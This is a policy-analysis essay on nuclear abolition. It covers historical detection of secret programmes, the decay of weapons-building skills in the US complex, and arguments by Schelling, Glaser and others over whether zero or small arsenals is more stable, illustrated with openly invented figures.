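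The known cases support this if suspicion counts as detection, but the agencies often got important details wrong. They identified the first Soviet plants by 1948, but according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, they had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, four years too late. They found China's enrichment plant two years before the country's first test but expected the plant to start work much later than it did. American teams visited Israel's reactor at Dimona, but Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* describes how the staff spent weeks disguising the site before each visit and hid an underground plant for separating plutonium. From 2002, Western governments suspected North Korea of enriching uranium, but outsiders first saw a centrifuge hall there in 2010, when the North Koreans chose to show one to American scientists.

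Iraq comes closest to refuting the claim that cheating would be noticed in time. Foreign governments had suspected its intentions since the late 1970s. But Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, reported that inspectors who arrived after the Gulf War found a factory for enriching uranium with electromagnets, part of a programme that employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Most experts had expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Without the war, suspicion alone might not have led anyone to the factory in time.

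The agencies then made the opposite mistake. In 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, while IAEA inspectors, as Kelley recounts, documented that it had none. *Misunderestimation* (2006) says that American intelligence overestimated some programmes and underestimated others. But a scholar writing for Good Authority, a political science site, calculates that American and British estimates of proliferation were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that continental European ones were wrong half the time. A country without access to American or British intelligence would therefore have less reason to feel safe.

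The historical record is also biased, because nobody can count the programmes that stayed secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) acknowledges this but argues that most successful programmes are probably known, because a state can't deter enemies who don't know about its bombs. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. This argument is persuasive about the past, but under a ban a state would have a strong reason to keep its first bombs secret, at least until it had enough to protect itself.

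The record suggests that cheating is most likely to be noticed when a state runs a complete secret programme, which needs mines, plants and a large workforce. The National Academies thought it very unlikely that such a programme could stay hidden for long. They were much less confident that anyone would notice a state assembling new weapons from material it had already hidden.

### How much warning is enough

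Gilinsky, in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, says that detection comes "in time" only if other countries can still use it to stop the bomb. Measured from the decision to build, the condition is:

time to detect + time to agree + time to act < breakout time

Suppose Varland has given up its plutonium and its enrichment plant, and would need five years to build a new plant in secret and make a bomb. Or suppose it has kept its plutonium and prepared everything else, so it would need only four weeks. The figures in this table are invented.

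| | Varland builds a secret plant | Varland uses stored plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 24 months | 1 week |
| Time to agree | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Time to act | 12 months | 1 week |
| Total | 48 months | 4 weeks |
| Breakout time | 60 months | 4 weeks |
| Result | 12 months to spare | too late |

If Varland uses stored plutonium, it gets a bomb before it can be stopped, even if inspectors notice the diversion within a week, rather than the month the IAEA aims for, and governments agree on a response faster than they ever have. If it builds a secret plant instead, governments have ample time to stop it, but only if they can agree within a year. After Natanz was exposed, they took 52 months to impose the first UN sanctions on Iran. At that speed, detection and response would take 88 months in total, and Varland would by then have had its bomb for more than two years.

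More frequent inspections would therefore help less than a longer breakout time or a faster decision. *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Muti, Christopher and Stott, 2023) adds that a state that has to reverse several disarmament measures gives others more chances to notice. Sharing intelligence would also save time. Britain and the United States knew about Libya's secret centrifuge programme in 2000, but the IAEA learned of it only in 2003.

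No amount of speed would help against a finished warhead that Varland hid before it disarmed. Its breakout time would be zero.

### Reports from citizens and scientists

People inside a programme might report cheating that monitoring equipment misses. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed laws that would make it every citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international body. Others have suggested rewards, asylum for informants and their families, and annual declarations by company directors that their firms had done no illegal nuclear work.

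The argument that insiders would expose cheating rests on how many people a bomb programme needs. South Africa's employed about 1,000 in all, and the National Academies thought that even an experienced state would need several hundred for a secret one. Any one of them could reveal it. Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995 and transformed the inspectors' work in Iraq. But the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years before an insider disclosed it, and South Africa's bombs were revealed by its president rather than by an informant.

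Informants may also come forward too late. The Washington Times (2003) reported that an Iraqi scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, had led American officials to centrifuge parts and documents buried in his rose garden. David Kay said that no normal inspection could have found them. Obeidi revealed them only after the invasion had removed the government he feared. Outside scientists may be slow to report what they have worked out. The physicist Gsponer (2001) says he had worked out by 1979 that Iraq meant to enrich uranium with electromagnets, but he did not write a report on it until 1995, four years after inspectors had found the equipment.

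Citizen reporting would probably work best against a large secret plant in a fairly open country, and worst against a small hidden stock that a few loyal people could look after.

### What a few hidden bombs would be worth

Inspectors do not need to find every bomb if a few hidden ones would make little difference. When the United States checked Soviet compliance with a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, it wanted to be sure of noticing about 50 hidden SS-20 missiles, which could have carried 150 warheads. Fewer would not have mattered because both countries had thousands of other weapons. Jerome Wiesner, John F. Kennedy's science adviser, had argued in 1961 that this tolerance must shrink as arsenals do. Allan Krass, an American specialist in verification, objected that Wiesner assumed states would distrust one another as much at the end of disarmament as at the start. Years of clean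 inspections might make them less worried about a small discrepancy.

A government with a few secret bombs would also find them hard to exploit. It could not threaten anyone without revealing them, and former nuclear powers could then build their own within weeks or months. Realist Revolt's *Wrong Guesses* adds that the bomb has often failed to get its owners what they wanted. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the American monopoly to help him in negotiations after the Second World War, but it did not. The United States later lost the Vietnam War despite having thousands of warheads. These examples suggest that a handful of bombs would not bring lasting power, although the bombs could still kill millions or protect a government while it attacked its neighbours.

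The argument is much weaker for the two countries with the largest stocks. If the National Academies were right, Russia or the United States could hide enough material for several hundred weapons. A state with that many could threaten to destroy its rivals' plants before they had rebuilt anything, and its monopoly might then last.

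## Whether weapons laboratories could stay ready without weapons

If Varland discovered a rival's hidden bombs, it could match them only if it could still build its own. By then, its designers and machinists might have had no warhead to work on for decades. The government could keep a weapons laboratory open just to preserve their skills. The United States has the best-documented experience of relying on laboratories and factories in this way, although it has always had thousands of warheads as well.

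### Factories in place of spare warheads

In 1994 the Clinton administration adopted a policy it called "lead and hedge". The United States would deploy fewer warheads but store many of those it withdrew, in case the world became more dangerous. George W. Bush's officials wanted to rely less on stored warheads and more on factories that could make new ones. As Ford recounts, Obama's officials kept this aim in their 2010 Nuclear Posture Review.

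The United States has still not finished those plants, and its officials now describe them mainly as a way to renew the arsenal. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds American warheads, also plans to add to the arsenal. According to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, the agency's goals include faster work on a warhead for a sea-launched cruise missile and at least two new "Rapid Capability" weapons.

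### What the laboratories told Ford

Ford interviewed experts at Los Alamos and Sandia, two American weapons laboratories, about what it would take to stay ready after abolition. They could not say how large a complex the country would need without knowing what it would want to rebuild. One asked whether the aim was the equivalent of an F-22 fighter or just a biplane. A few crude bombs might be enough to threaten cities, but a state that wanted to destroy the plants where a rival was rebuilding its weapons would need more bombs and more accurate missiles. Ford found almost no serious work on this choice.

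The size of the factories would depend on how quickly a country might need to rebuild its arsenal. The plant for plutonium cores at Los Alamos was meant to make at most 80 a year, enough to maintain an existing arsenal but perhaps far too few to rebuild one quickly. Keeping a larger plant idle would not save much money. When the United States halved its rate of warhead production in the early 1990s, the cost of the weapons complex hardly fell, because most of it was fixed.

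Training new designers would be harder still. Designers told Ford that they learned their craft by working on weapons beside experienced colleagues. In the late 1990s about 60 per cent of the designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65. The laboratories had already struggled to recruit after the Cold War, when the work no longer felt urgent, and a disarmed state would have to recruit people for careers in weapons it hoped never to build.

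The United States has trained designers without nuclear tests since 1992. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson describes how they instead use supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers told him that this work develops and tests designers' judgment as nuclear tests once did, though others dispute this. American designers also have real warheads to inspect and repair, but Varland's designers would not.

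Aircraft would be fairly easy to keep ready, since the air force could retain the right fittings and electronics and occasionally train its pilots. Nuclear missiles would be harder to preserve unless the state kept similar ones for conventional warheads. Ford suggested designing a warhead that would fit many kinds of missile, but the state would probably have to develop it before it disarmed.

Weapons designers would also be useful to inspectors, because they would know what a foreign weapons programme looks like. For this reason, the Acheson–Lilienthal advisers wanted the international authority they proposed to do its own research on atomic explosives. But a national laboratory could use the same experts to rearm. Ford feared a vicious circle in which states kept larger hedges because they doubted the inspections, and the larger hedges made inspection harder.

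He also doubted that a democracy would keep paying for this. The defence analyst Peter Wilson expected politicians to forget about a capability that nobody used. Under American law and policy, for example, the Nevada test site was supposed to be able to resume nuclear testing within two years of an order, but Ford heard that its readiness had long been more theoretical than real.

### Skill that is not in the blueprints

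The designers' remarks about apprenticeship fit an argument that the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire by practice and pass on in person. Even if the written record survives in a library, tacit knowledge can be lost when the last people who have it die, and their successors then have to reinvent it. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that nuclear weapons might in this sense be "uninvented" if nobody designed or built one for about two generations.

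Their first evidence was the wartime project at Los Alamos. Physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943, and some thought the rest would be easy once they had the material. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, estimated that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Early plans for the laboratory provided for fewer than fifty people, but by 1945 it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The staff had to learn to purify plutonium, shape uranium, and even build the gun for the simplest bomb, because no military gun was fast and light enough.

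MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff, and compared the programmes of other countries. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to test a copy. Producing the plutonium took much of that time, so the difficulty of learning the craft can explain only part of the delay. Still, MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the Soviet and British programmes had to reinvent much of what they tried to copy.

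They admitted three limits to their argument. A later builder knows from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task is, it can borrow skills from civil nuclear power and conventional weapons work, and there may be simpler ways to make a crude bomb that works. All three apply to Varland, which would still have its reactors, fuel plants and an ordinary arms industry.

### Three physicists at Livermore

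An American experiment of the 1960s suggests that designing a nuclear weapon, at least, requires little skill passed down from earlier designers. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one using only public information. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory made them communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that no one could give them hints through facial expressions. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the heavily censored record.

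They chose to design a plutonium bomb of the Nagasaki type, partly because it was a more interesting problem than the simpler uranium gun. They finished the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Livermore's experts judged that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion roughly the size of Hiroshima's. It would have been too large for a missile, but an aircraft or truck could have carried it.

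This "Nth Country Experiment" is good evidence that Varland could still design a basic bomb after closing its laboratory and burning its blueprints. The three physicists ranked in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics, had access to Livermore's computers, and knew, unlike the wartime scientists, that a bomb was possible. But a former nuclear power could easily find people and computers as good.

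The experiment provides much less evidence about manufacture, because nobody built the bomb. Its planners assumed the country would have explosives plants, workshops, a 200-megawatt reactor and several hundred people to make the plutonium. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that designing a bomb on paper is a small task compared with producing the material, casting the explosives and assembling the device safely. James Frank, who edited the Livermore report, also thought blueprints could convey only part of what a builder needs.

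The physicists also did not think they could design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. A disarmed state that wanted one without testing would have to reproduce an old design. The American record since 1989 shows how difficult that can be.

### Remaking old parts

The United States made its plutonium cores, known as pits, at Rocky Flats in Colorado until 1989. The plant had badly contaminated its site, and it closed in the middle of a production run for the W88, a submarine missile warhead. Los Alamos later set out to make the same core and completed the first one in 2003, but the NNSA did not accept one for the arsenal until 2007. Rocky Flats had shaped the metal by working it, while Los Alamos cast it, which slightly changed how the core performed. Scientists had to show, without a nuclear test, that the difference was harmless. One expert told Ford that relearning the work after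 ten years had been very hard, and wondered whether anyone could do it after fifty.

Los Alamos made 31 of these cores between 2007 and 2011, according to Liang (2026) in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*. The government has since planned to make 30 a year there and another 50 a year at Savannah River in South Carolina. The law required at least 10 in fiscal year 2024 and 20 in 2025, but the NNSA would not tell The Washington Times (2025) whether it had met those targets. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, now wants Los Alamos to make 100 by December 2028 but did not say how many it had finished so far, Salem (2026) reports in *Williams*. The Savannah River plant may not be complete until September 2035 and is expected to cost more than $22 billion. Congress's auditors found in GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) that the combined delays on the NNSA's major construction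 projects had grown from 9 years to 30 in about two years.

Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead, was harder to recover because almost nobody remembered how to make it. The factory had last produced it in the 1980s and kept few records, and nearly all the experts had left. When the NNSA began planning to refurbish the warhead in 2000, it found it could no longer make the material. Engineers developed a new process, but the product was not good enough, and they did not succeed until 2008. They learned only later that the original process had accidentally introduced an impurity that improved the material, and that the modern version was too pure. Keeping the old workers might not have solved the problem, since they had not known about the impurity either.

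A third case ended last month. On 5 November 2026, the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* announced that the Y-12 plant in Tennessee could again make "binary" alloy, which is used in the cases that enclose a warhead's main components. The country had relied on a limited stock of old material for two decades.

These cases are strong evidence that a state can lose manufacturing skills even while spending billions of dollars on a large arsenal. They are weaker evidence about how long an emergency programme would take. The United States was trying to match sophisticated old designs, under modern safety rules and without nuclear tests, and it had enough warheads to wait. A government in a hurry could accept a heavier, less reliable weapon that didn't need Fogbank.

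Plutonium cores also last much longer than the skill of making them. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, estimated in 2006 that most types would work for at least a century. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The U.S. government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, say those now in the arsenal are about 37 to 48 years old. A state that secretly kept finished cores could therefore skip making new ones, which Los Alamos has had so much trouble doing.

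### If one side forgets first

Nick Ritchie regards this kind of loss as a way to make disarmament last. His *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs that falls apart unless people keep maintaining it. His example is the decline of the American complex after the Cold War. By Ford's count, the number of main sites fell from 15 in 1980 to eight by 2005, while the workforce aged and production lines closed. The United States had not decided to disarm, so a state that deliberately dismantled its complex could presumably go much further.

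Ford reports that some supporters of disarmament like virtual arsenals because they expect the owners to gradually forget how to rebuild their weapons, which would end the arsenals' value as a hedge. He worried that some countries would forget sooner than others. A dictatorship might order its weapon makers to stay in their jobs, while a democracy would have to compete with private employers to keep them.

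The earlier example illustrates the danger. Varland's neighbour takes three weeks to discover a breakout and two more to decide to respond. Suppose each country needs ten weeks to build a weapon if it has kept its skills, and a year if it has lost them.

| | Varland's first weapon | Neighbour's first weapon | Neighbour's warning time | Varland's monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their skills | week 10 | week 15 | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
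| Both lose their skills | week 52 | week 57 | 49 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Only the neighbour loses them | week 10 | week 57 | 7 weeks | 47 weeks |

If both countries forget how to build weapons, neither gains a longer monopoly and each has most of a year to stop the other, but if only one forgets, its rival could be the sole nuclear power for almost a year. Michael Mazarr thought unequal decay would be easy to manage, because a difference of a few hundred weapons would not let one side destroy the other's forces. Ford replied that a few hundred could be decisive against some countries, and that a problem like Fogbank could delay one side by months or years at the start of a race.

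States could reduce the difference by designing, before they disarmed, a simple warhead that less experienced workers could build. France did something similar in the 1990s, when it tested a simplified version of its main warhead so that it could maintain the weapon without further tests. A simple design would stay buildable for longer than the W88, but it would also keep breakout times short for everyone, including a violator. Nuclear powers' other methods of preserving skill would not be available at zero, because they require continued work on real weapons. Britain stretches out its warhead work to keep its staff busy, and Russia's regular remanufacturing has the same effect.

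A disarmed power could therefore probably keep the ability to make a crude bomb, even without a dedicated laboratory, but would struggle to keep the ability to make a modern arsenal. Whether it should try depends mainly on whether its rivals do. Even if Varland kept its laboratory open, it might not know how much the staff could still do, just as the United States didn't discover that it could no longer make Fogbank until it needed some.

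## Whether zero is more or less stable than small arsenals

If Varland and its neighbour both know how to rebuild nuclear weapons, either might start in a crisis because it fears the other is about to. Crisis stability is the absence of a strong incentive to strike or rearm first when war seems possible. American strategists, including Thomas Schelling, one of the most influential, spent much of the Cold War learning how to give nuclear arsenals this stability. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that supporters of abolition had hardly begun to ask how a disarmed world could have it too.

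### The race that Schelling feared

Schelling started from what it means to have the bomb. In 1976, two years after India tested a nuclear device, he had argued that whether India had a finished weapon mattered less than how many it could make and how soon. He wrote that Switzerland did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. By this standard, every former nuclear power would still have the bomb after abolition. Schelling also expected a responsible government to make sure it had fissile material for an emergency, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. That government would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

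If a major war seemed likely, each government would expect its rivals to start rebuilding and would hurry to get usable weapons first. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's laboratories, plants and stores while it built more weapons and demanded surrender. It could threaten to do so unless the enemy stopped work and let foreign teams search for and dismantle its programme. Or it could try to kill the enemy's leaders with a nuclear strike. A government could present any of these actions as self-defence.

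Governments would foresee this and prepare for it in peacetime. Schelling imagined a dozen or so countries with plans to rebuild nuclear weapons quickly, lists of foreign plants to attack, and regular drills. He concluded that every crisis would be a nuclear crisis and that the urge to strike first would dominate.

Ford quotes the strategist Herman Kahn, who wrote in 1960 that a country with a clear lead in rearming might feel it was performing "a great public service" by eliminating its opponent before the balance of terror returned. Critics often compare a rearmament race to the summer of 1914. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before the larger but slower Russian army was ready, so once Russia mobilised, German commanders felt they could not wait.

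Some history supports Schelling's argument. As he pointed out, no country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but the United States invented them during the war and used them within weeks of its first test. In May 1967, just before war with its neighbours, Israel hurriedly assembled its first crude nuclear devices, according to the retired Israeli general Yitzhak Yaakov. But Israel did not use them, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it had a nuclear monopoly and knew that Moscow was trying to build a bomb. Schelling also listed wars, from Korea to the Falklands, in which a nuclear-armed country fought a non-nuclear one without using the bomb. Using a monopoly seems far more tempting in an all-out war than in peacetime or a limited war, so Schelling's argument is strongest if an all-out war has already begun.

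### How long a monopoly would last

The danger depends partly on how long the winner of the race would be the only country with nuclear weapons:

monopoly = rival's delay + rival's rebuilding time − violator's rebuilding time

The delay covers the time taken to detect the violation and decide to respond. The first row of the table uses the invented figures from the earlier example of Varland and its neighbour, and the other rows vary them. All figures are in weeks.

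| | Rival's delay | Rival's rebuilding time | Violator's rebuilding time | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speeds, slow response | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Equal speeds, quick response | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Slower rival | 5 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Faster rival | 2 | 6 | 10 | none |

If both countries can rebuild equally fast, quick detection can reduce the violator's monopoly to almost nothing. In the last row, the rival rebuilds faster and finishes two weeks before the violator. But a country that can rebuild so fast might itself be tempted to cheat. If it started first and the slower country responded after two weeks, it would have a monopoly for six weeks (2 + 10 − 6). Equal speeds are therefore safer than an advantage for either side, even the side that intends to keep the treaty.

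A lead of a few weeks could be enough to make the monopoly permanent. Suppose Varland makes its first bomb in week ten and another every week after that, and its neighbour could build bombs at any of four known sites. If the neighbour is five weeks behind, Varland will have four bombs by week 13 and can destroy all four sites before the neighbour finishes its first. If the neighbour is only one week behind, Varland will have just one bomb to use before the neighbour has one too.

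Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, attacked "the flawed case for nuclear disarmament" in a 1998 article. Ten years later, in a chapter of *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus*, edited by Michael May, he set out four conditions for a stable zero: rivals would have to rebuild at similar speeds, rebuild slowly, detect a breakout quickly, and be able to rebuild even after an attack. The example shows why he wanted rebuilding to be slow. If both countries are equally slow, the violator's monopoly is no shorter, but it has fewer bombs to use during that time. At one bomb every four weeks, Varland would have only two before its neighbour built its first, and two of the four sites would survive.

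Glaser thought these conditions would be extremely difficult to meet. Governments would have to match one another's civil nuclear industries, give inspectors unlimited access to every relevant site, and restrict any conventional forces that could attack a rival's plants. They would also have to match any missile defences, which Glaser expected to be even harder.

Some supporters of abolition think uncertainty would help keep zero stable, because a violator could never be sure that its rival had no hidden bombs or would lose the race to rearm. Glaser replied that a government facing a dangerous enemy wants to be confident of its own deterrent and would not rely on the enemy's doubts for its survival.

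### Whether to start

Even if neither government wants a race, each has to guess what the other will do. Suppose Varland and its neighbour must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to rearm. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome would be for Varland, and the neighbour's scores mirror them.

| | Neighbour abstains | Neighbour rearms |
|---|---|---|
| Varland abstains | 4 | 0 |
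| Varland rearms | 3 | 2 |

Varland would most like both countries to abstain, and its worst outcome is to be the only one without weapons. Let p be the probability Varland assigns to its neighbour abstaining. On average, abstaining scores 4p and rearming scores 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals p + 2. Abstaining is better only if p is greater than two-thirds.

That threshold is hard to meet in a crisis, because each government also has to consider what the other believes. Varland might think its neighbour is 80 per cent likely to abstain, and so decide to abstain too. If it then learns that the neighbour thinks Varland is only 60 per cent likely to abstain, it has to expect the neighbour to rearm, and it no longer has a reason to abstain. Two governments that both prefer peace could therefore end up with payoffs of 2 each instead of 4.

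Suppose instead that a country that rearmed alone could dictate terms to the other, which raises its score from 3 to 5. Rearming now scores 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for any probability p. Varland should rearm even if it is sure its neighbour will not, and no promise or reassurance can change that. Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

Protecting the means of rebuilding would have the opposite effect. If Varland's plants would survive an attack, being caught unarmed would be a setback rather than a disaster. If that raises Varland's worst score from 0 to 1, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half.

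Real governments can also watch one another, start slowly or negotiate. Schelling himself thought that rivals might, just possibly, agree in the middle of a crisis to build small arsenals of equal strength, checked by the inspectors who had been policing the ban. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, also object that simple models of deterrence leave out emotion and the biases that affect every decision, such as discounting unwelcome evidence. These omissions make the models' exact thresholds unreliable. But fear and bias could as easily make a government too suspicious as too trusting, so the objection doesn't show that zero is any safer.

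### Replies to Schelling

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) argued that Schelling had greatly overrated what a few bombs can do. Bollfrass, who worked on disarmament at the Stimson Center, an American think tank, relied on the writer Ward Wilson, who held that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, Union forces burned Atlanta and captured the Confederate capital, but the fighting ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. If a handful of bombs could not defeat an army, a government would gain little by winning the race to rearm and have less to fear from losing it. The lone rearmer would then score at most 3 in the game.

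This is a good argument against expecting a few bombs to bring world domination. But the first country to rearm in Schelling's account could bomb the plants where its enemy was rebuilding, rather than cities or armies. Those plants are fixed, few and hard to replace.

Bollfrass also argued that the great powers would disarm only after they had concluded that the weapons were of little use and the United States and Russia were on better terms, so they would weigh the costs of rearming calmly. That may be true of the governments that sign the treaty, but their successors could disagree. Bollfrass did not answer Schelling's earlier question about what other countries would do if an American political party campaigned to leave the treaty. He also thought that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a bomb, but the National Academies thought that Britain,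 France and China could too.

Jonathan Schell's *The Abolition* appeared 25 years before Schelling's essay but addresses the same danger. Ford quotes Schell as writing that the most important question about a disarmed world is whether any nation could defeat or blackmail another by suddenly or secretly rearming. Schell answered that none could if its victim's ability to rebuild was certain to survive a first strike. He and Schelling largely agreed about what stability requires, but Schell thought governments could arrange it. He also expected the nuclear balance at zero to be simpler than the Cold War's, while Ford expected it to be much more complicated because many countries would be guarding against one another's ability to rebuild and against several rivals acting together.

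Scott Sagan accepted more of Schelling's case. In *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009), he agreed that the ability to rearm could be dangerous in a war or deep crisis between former nuclear powers, but he thought it could also restrain them. He wanted inspections strong enough that nobody could start rearming unseen. In the model above, such inspections shorten the delay, which is the easiest part of the monopoly to reduce.

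Sagan argued that disarmed powers would punish violators more readily because they could no longer rely on their own arsenals. He took this argument from Glaser's 1998 article, even though Glaser opposed abolition. The argument applies mainly to small violators, since few countries would dare to punish a great power.

Others have doubted that the winner of a race to rearm would strike. Michael Mazarr thought governments were highly unlikely to adopt plans to launch weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Bruce Blair argued that a race would grow less dangerous once each side had a few weapons ready, which would act as "ballast". Ford replied that Mazarr was relying on declared doctrine to restrain a country that might be losing a war. He called Blair's argument an astonishing concession, because if a few finished weapons calm a crisis, it is hard to see why governments should give up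 their last few.

### The case for stopping short of zero

Glaser preferred small arsenals for roughly that reason. He suggested that the United States could keep between many tens and a couple of hundred warheads. A country with even a few weapons that would survive an attack has much less to fear from a rival's hidden bombs, because the rival cannot gain a monopoly. If Varland and its neighbour were each allowed 100 well-protected warheads and the neighbour hid 20 more, an attack on Varland would still bring terrible retaliation.

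The game above changes in the same way if Varland is choosing between keeping to an agreed limit and secretly building more. Suppose keeping to the limit while the neighbour cheats now scores 3 instead of 0, because Varland can still retaliate. Keeping to the limit then scores p + 3 on average and cheating scores p + 2, so Varland does better by keeping to the limit whatever it expects its neighbour to do.

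Glaser's main argument against going from small arsenals to zero was political. He reasoned that if the great powers ever trusted each other enough to disarm completely, they would already be in almost no danger of nuclear war, so disarmament would add little. It might even damage their relations, because a country whose safety depended on small changes in a rival's forces would have to treat every minor quarrel as a possible threat. Countries with a few survivable weapons could let such quarrels pass. Supporters of abolition can reply that good relations do not last for ever, and that if they broke down, it would be better to have no weapons ready to fire. Both points are reasonable, but they start from good relations that the nuclear powers do not have now. In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Perkovich wrote that these powers also fear a rival might try to overthrow their governments,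 perhaps with new technologies that it hopes would let it win without an all-out nuclear war.

Michael Quinlan is often grouped with these critics. According to Sokolski's *Sir Quinlan*, he helped shape much of Britain's nuclear weapons policy. In an essay reprinted in May's volume, Quinlan feared that advanced countries that fought each other after abolition would be strongly tempted to rearm, if only in case the enemy did. He thought it imprudent to rely on the prospect of a rearmament race to prevent war, because that would require wisdom and foresight from governments everywhere. He also stressed that having no nuclear weapons is very different from having a modest number.

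But Quinlan also warned that the danger might be greatest when arsenals were very small, because a given amount of cheating or inequality would then matter more, and he wanted governments to take abolition seriously as a long-term goal. Sagan replied that Quinlan's point about wisdom applied even more strongly to a world with many nuclear arsenals. He wrote that no international system can guarantee prudence, but that a lapse would do less harm if nobody had nuclear weapons. This reply is convincing against a world with many nuclear powers, but Glaser was defending a world with only a few.

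It is not clear how governments could agree on that world. Roger Speed, replying to Glaser in the same volume, asked why a country that never meant to reach zero would cut its arsenal to 100 warheads when it would feel safer with 500 or 1,500. He also noted that 100 warheads could destroy any country as a functioning society, and that countries without nuclear weapons would still resent those that had them. Glaser left open which countries could keep weapons and whether they would all have the same number. An equal limit would not make them equally safe, since two allies with 100 warheads each could aim 200 at a third country.

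### Whether enough warheads would survive

Small arsenals prevent a monopoly only if some of the weapons would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. Suppose that each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. A state with ten warheads would then have a 35 per cent chance of losing them all (0.9¹⁰), while a state with a hundred would have a 0.003 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰⁰). An attacker might risk a strike on the smaller arsenal but would be very unlikely to risk one on the larger.

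Missile defences would make the gamble more attractive. If they stopped 80 per cent of the warheads that survived, each of the original warheads would have only a 2 per cent chance of getting through.

| Chance that no warhead gets through | 10 warheads | 100 warheads | 500 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% destroyed, no defences | 35% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 90% destroyed, defences stop 80% of the rest | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
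| 50% destroyed, no defences | 0.1% | practically none | practically none |

At this scale, hiding weapons improves safety more than adding to them. Ten warheads that each have an even chance of surviving are much safer than ten that are easy to find. With these defences in place, the hidden ten would still be as safe as ten exposed warheads facing no defences.

The figures also assume that every warhead is a separate target. A hundred warheads in two storage sites are only two targets, and if each site has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing everything is 81 per cent. Britain avoids this by putting its warheads on submarines and always keeping at least one at sea, but a submarine is one target however many warheads it carries. If an enemy had a 10 per cent chance of finding and sinking each submarine, the chance of losing the whole deterrent would be 10 per cent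 with one submarine at sea and 0.1 per cent with three. A small arsenal may therefore need a large and expensive fleet.

Between 2014 and 2016, Reppy and Kelleher held five workshops on how arsenals could safely fall to very low numbers, and drew on papers written for them. One contributor, George Lewis, concluded that missile defences would become destabilising once the largest arsenals fell below about 500 warheads, unless governments limited their spread. Otherwise, countries would be tempted to build more warheads to ensure that enough got through. Reppy and Kelleher also rejected a fixed balance as the goal, because politics and technology would keep upsetting it. They wanted arrangements that correct themselves after a shock, as an economy does when investment flows to where it is needed. These are specialists' judgments, not results from a war game or a formal model, but the survival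 figures are consistent with Lewis's warning.

Some proposals would weaken small arsenals in the hope of making them less threatening. Speed suggested that, until governments were ready for zero, each country store its warheads on its own soil in scattered, hardened bunkers, apart from its missiles. UN troops would guard the warheads, and the Security Council would release them only to deter a country that cheated. Schelling feared that separate storage would let an enemy disarm a country by destroying the missiles, the warheads or the roads between them, and that inspections would reveal the warheads' locations. Scattering the bunkers would help, but a warhead in a known bunker is still easier to find than one on a submarine at sea.

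A 1993 RAND study for the US Air Force combined small arsenals with the ability to rebuild. As Ford describes it, the great powers would keep a few weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands, and stay able to build hundreds more, or even one or two thousand, within months. The weapons they kept would prevent any one country from gaining a monopoly, and the ability to build more would discourage a large-scale breakout. But the plan would also preserve the industry needed for a new arms race, and countries without weapons would have even more reason to call it unfair.

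### How often, and how many deaths

A crisis between disarmed powers could be more likely to turn nuclear than one between powers with small arsenals, because each disarmed power would be racing to rearm. But the war might be much less destructive, with perhaps only a few crude bombs used. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for a serious crisis between great powers.

| | Chance that the crisis turns nuclear | Deaths if it does | Average deaths per crisis |
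|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4% | 2 million | 80,000 |
| Small arsenals | 1% | 20 million | 200,000 |
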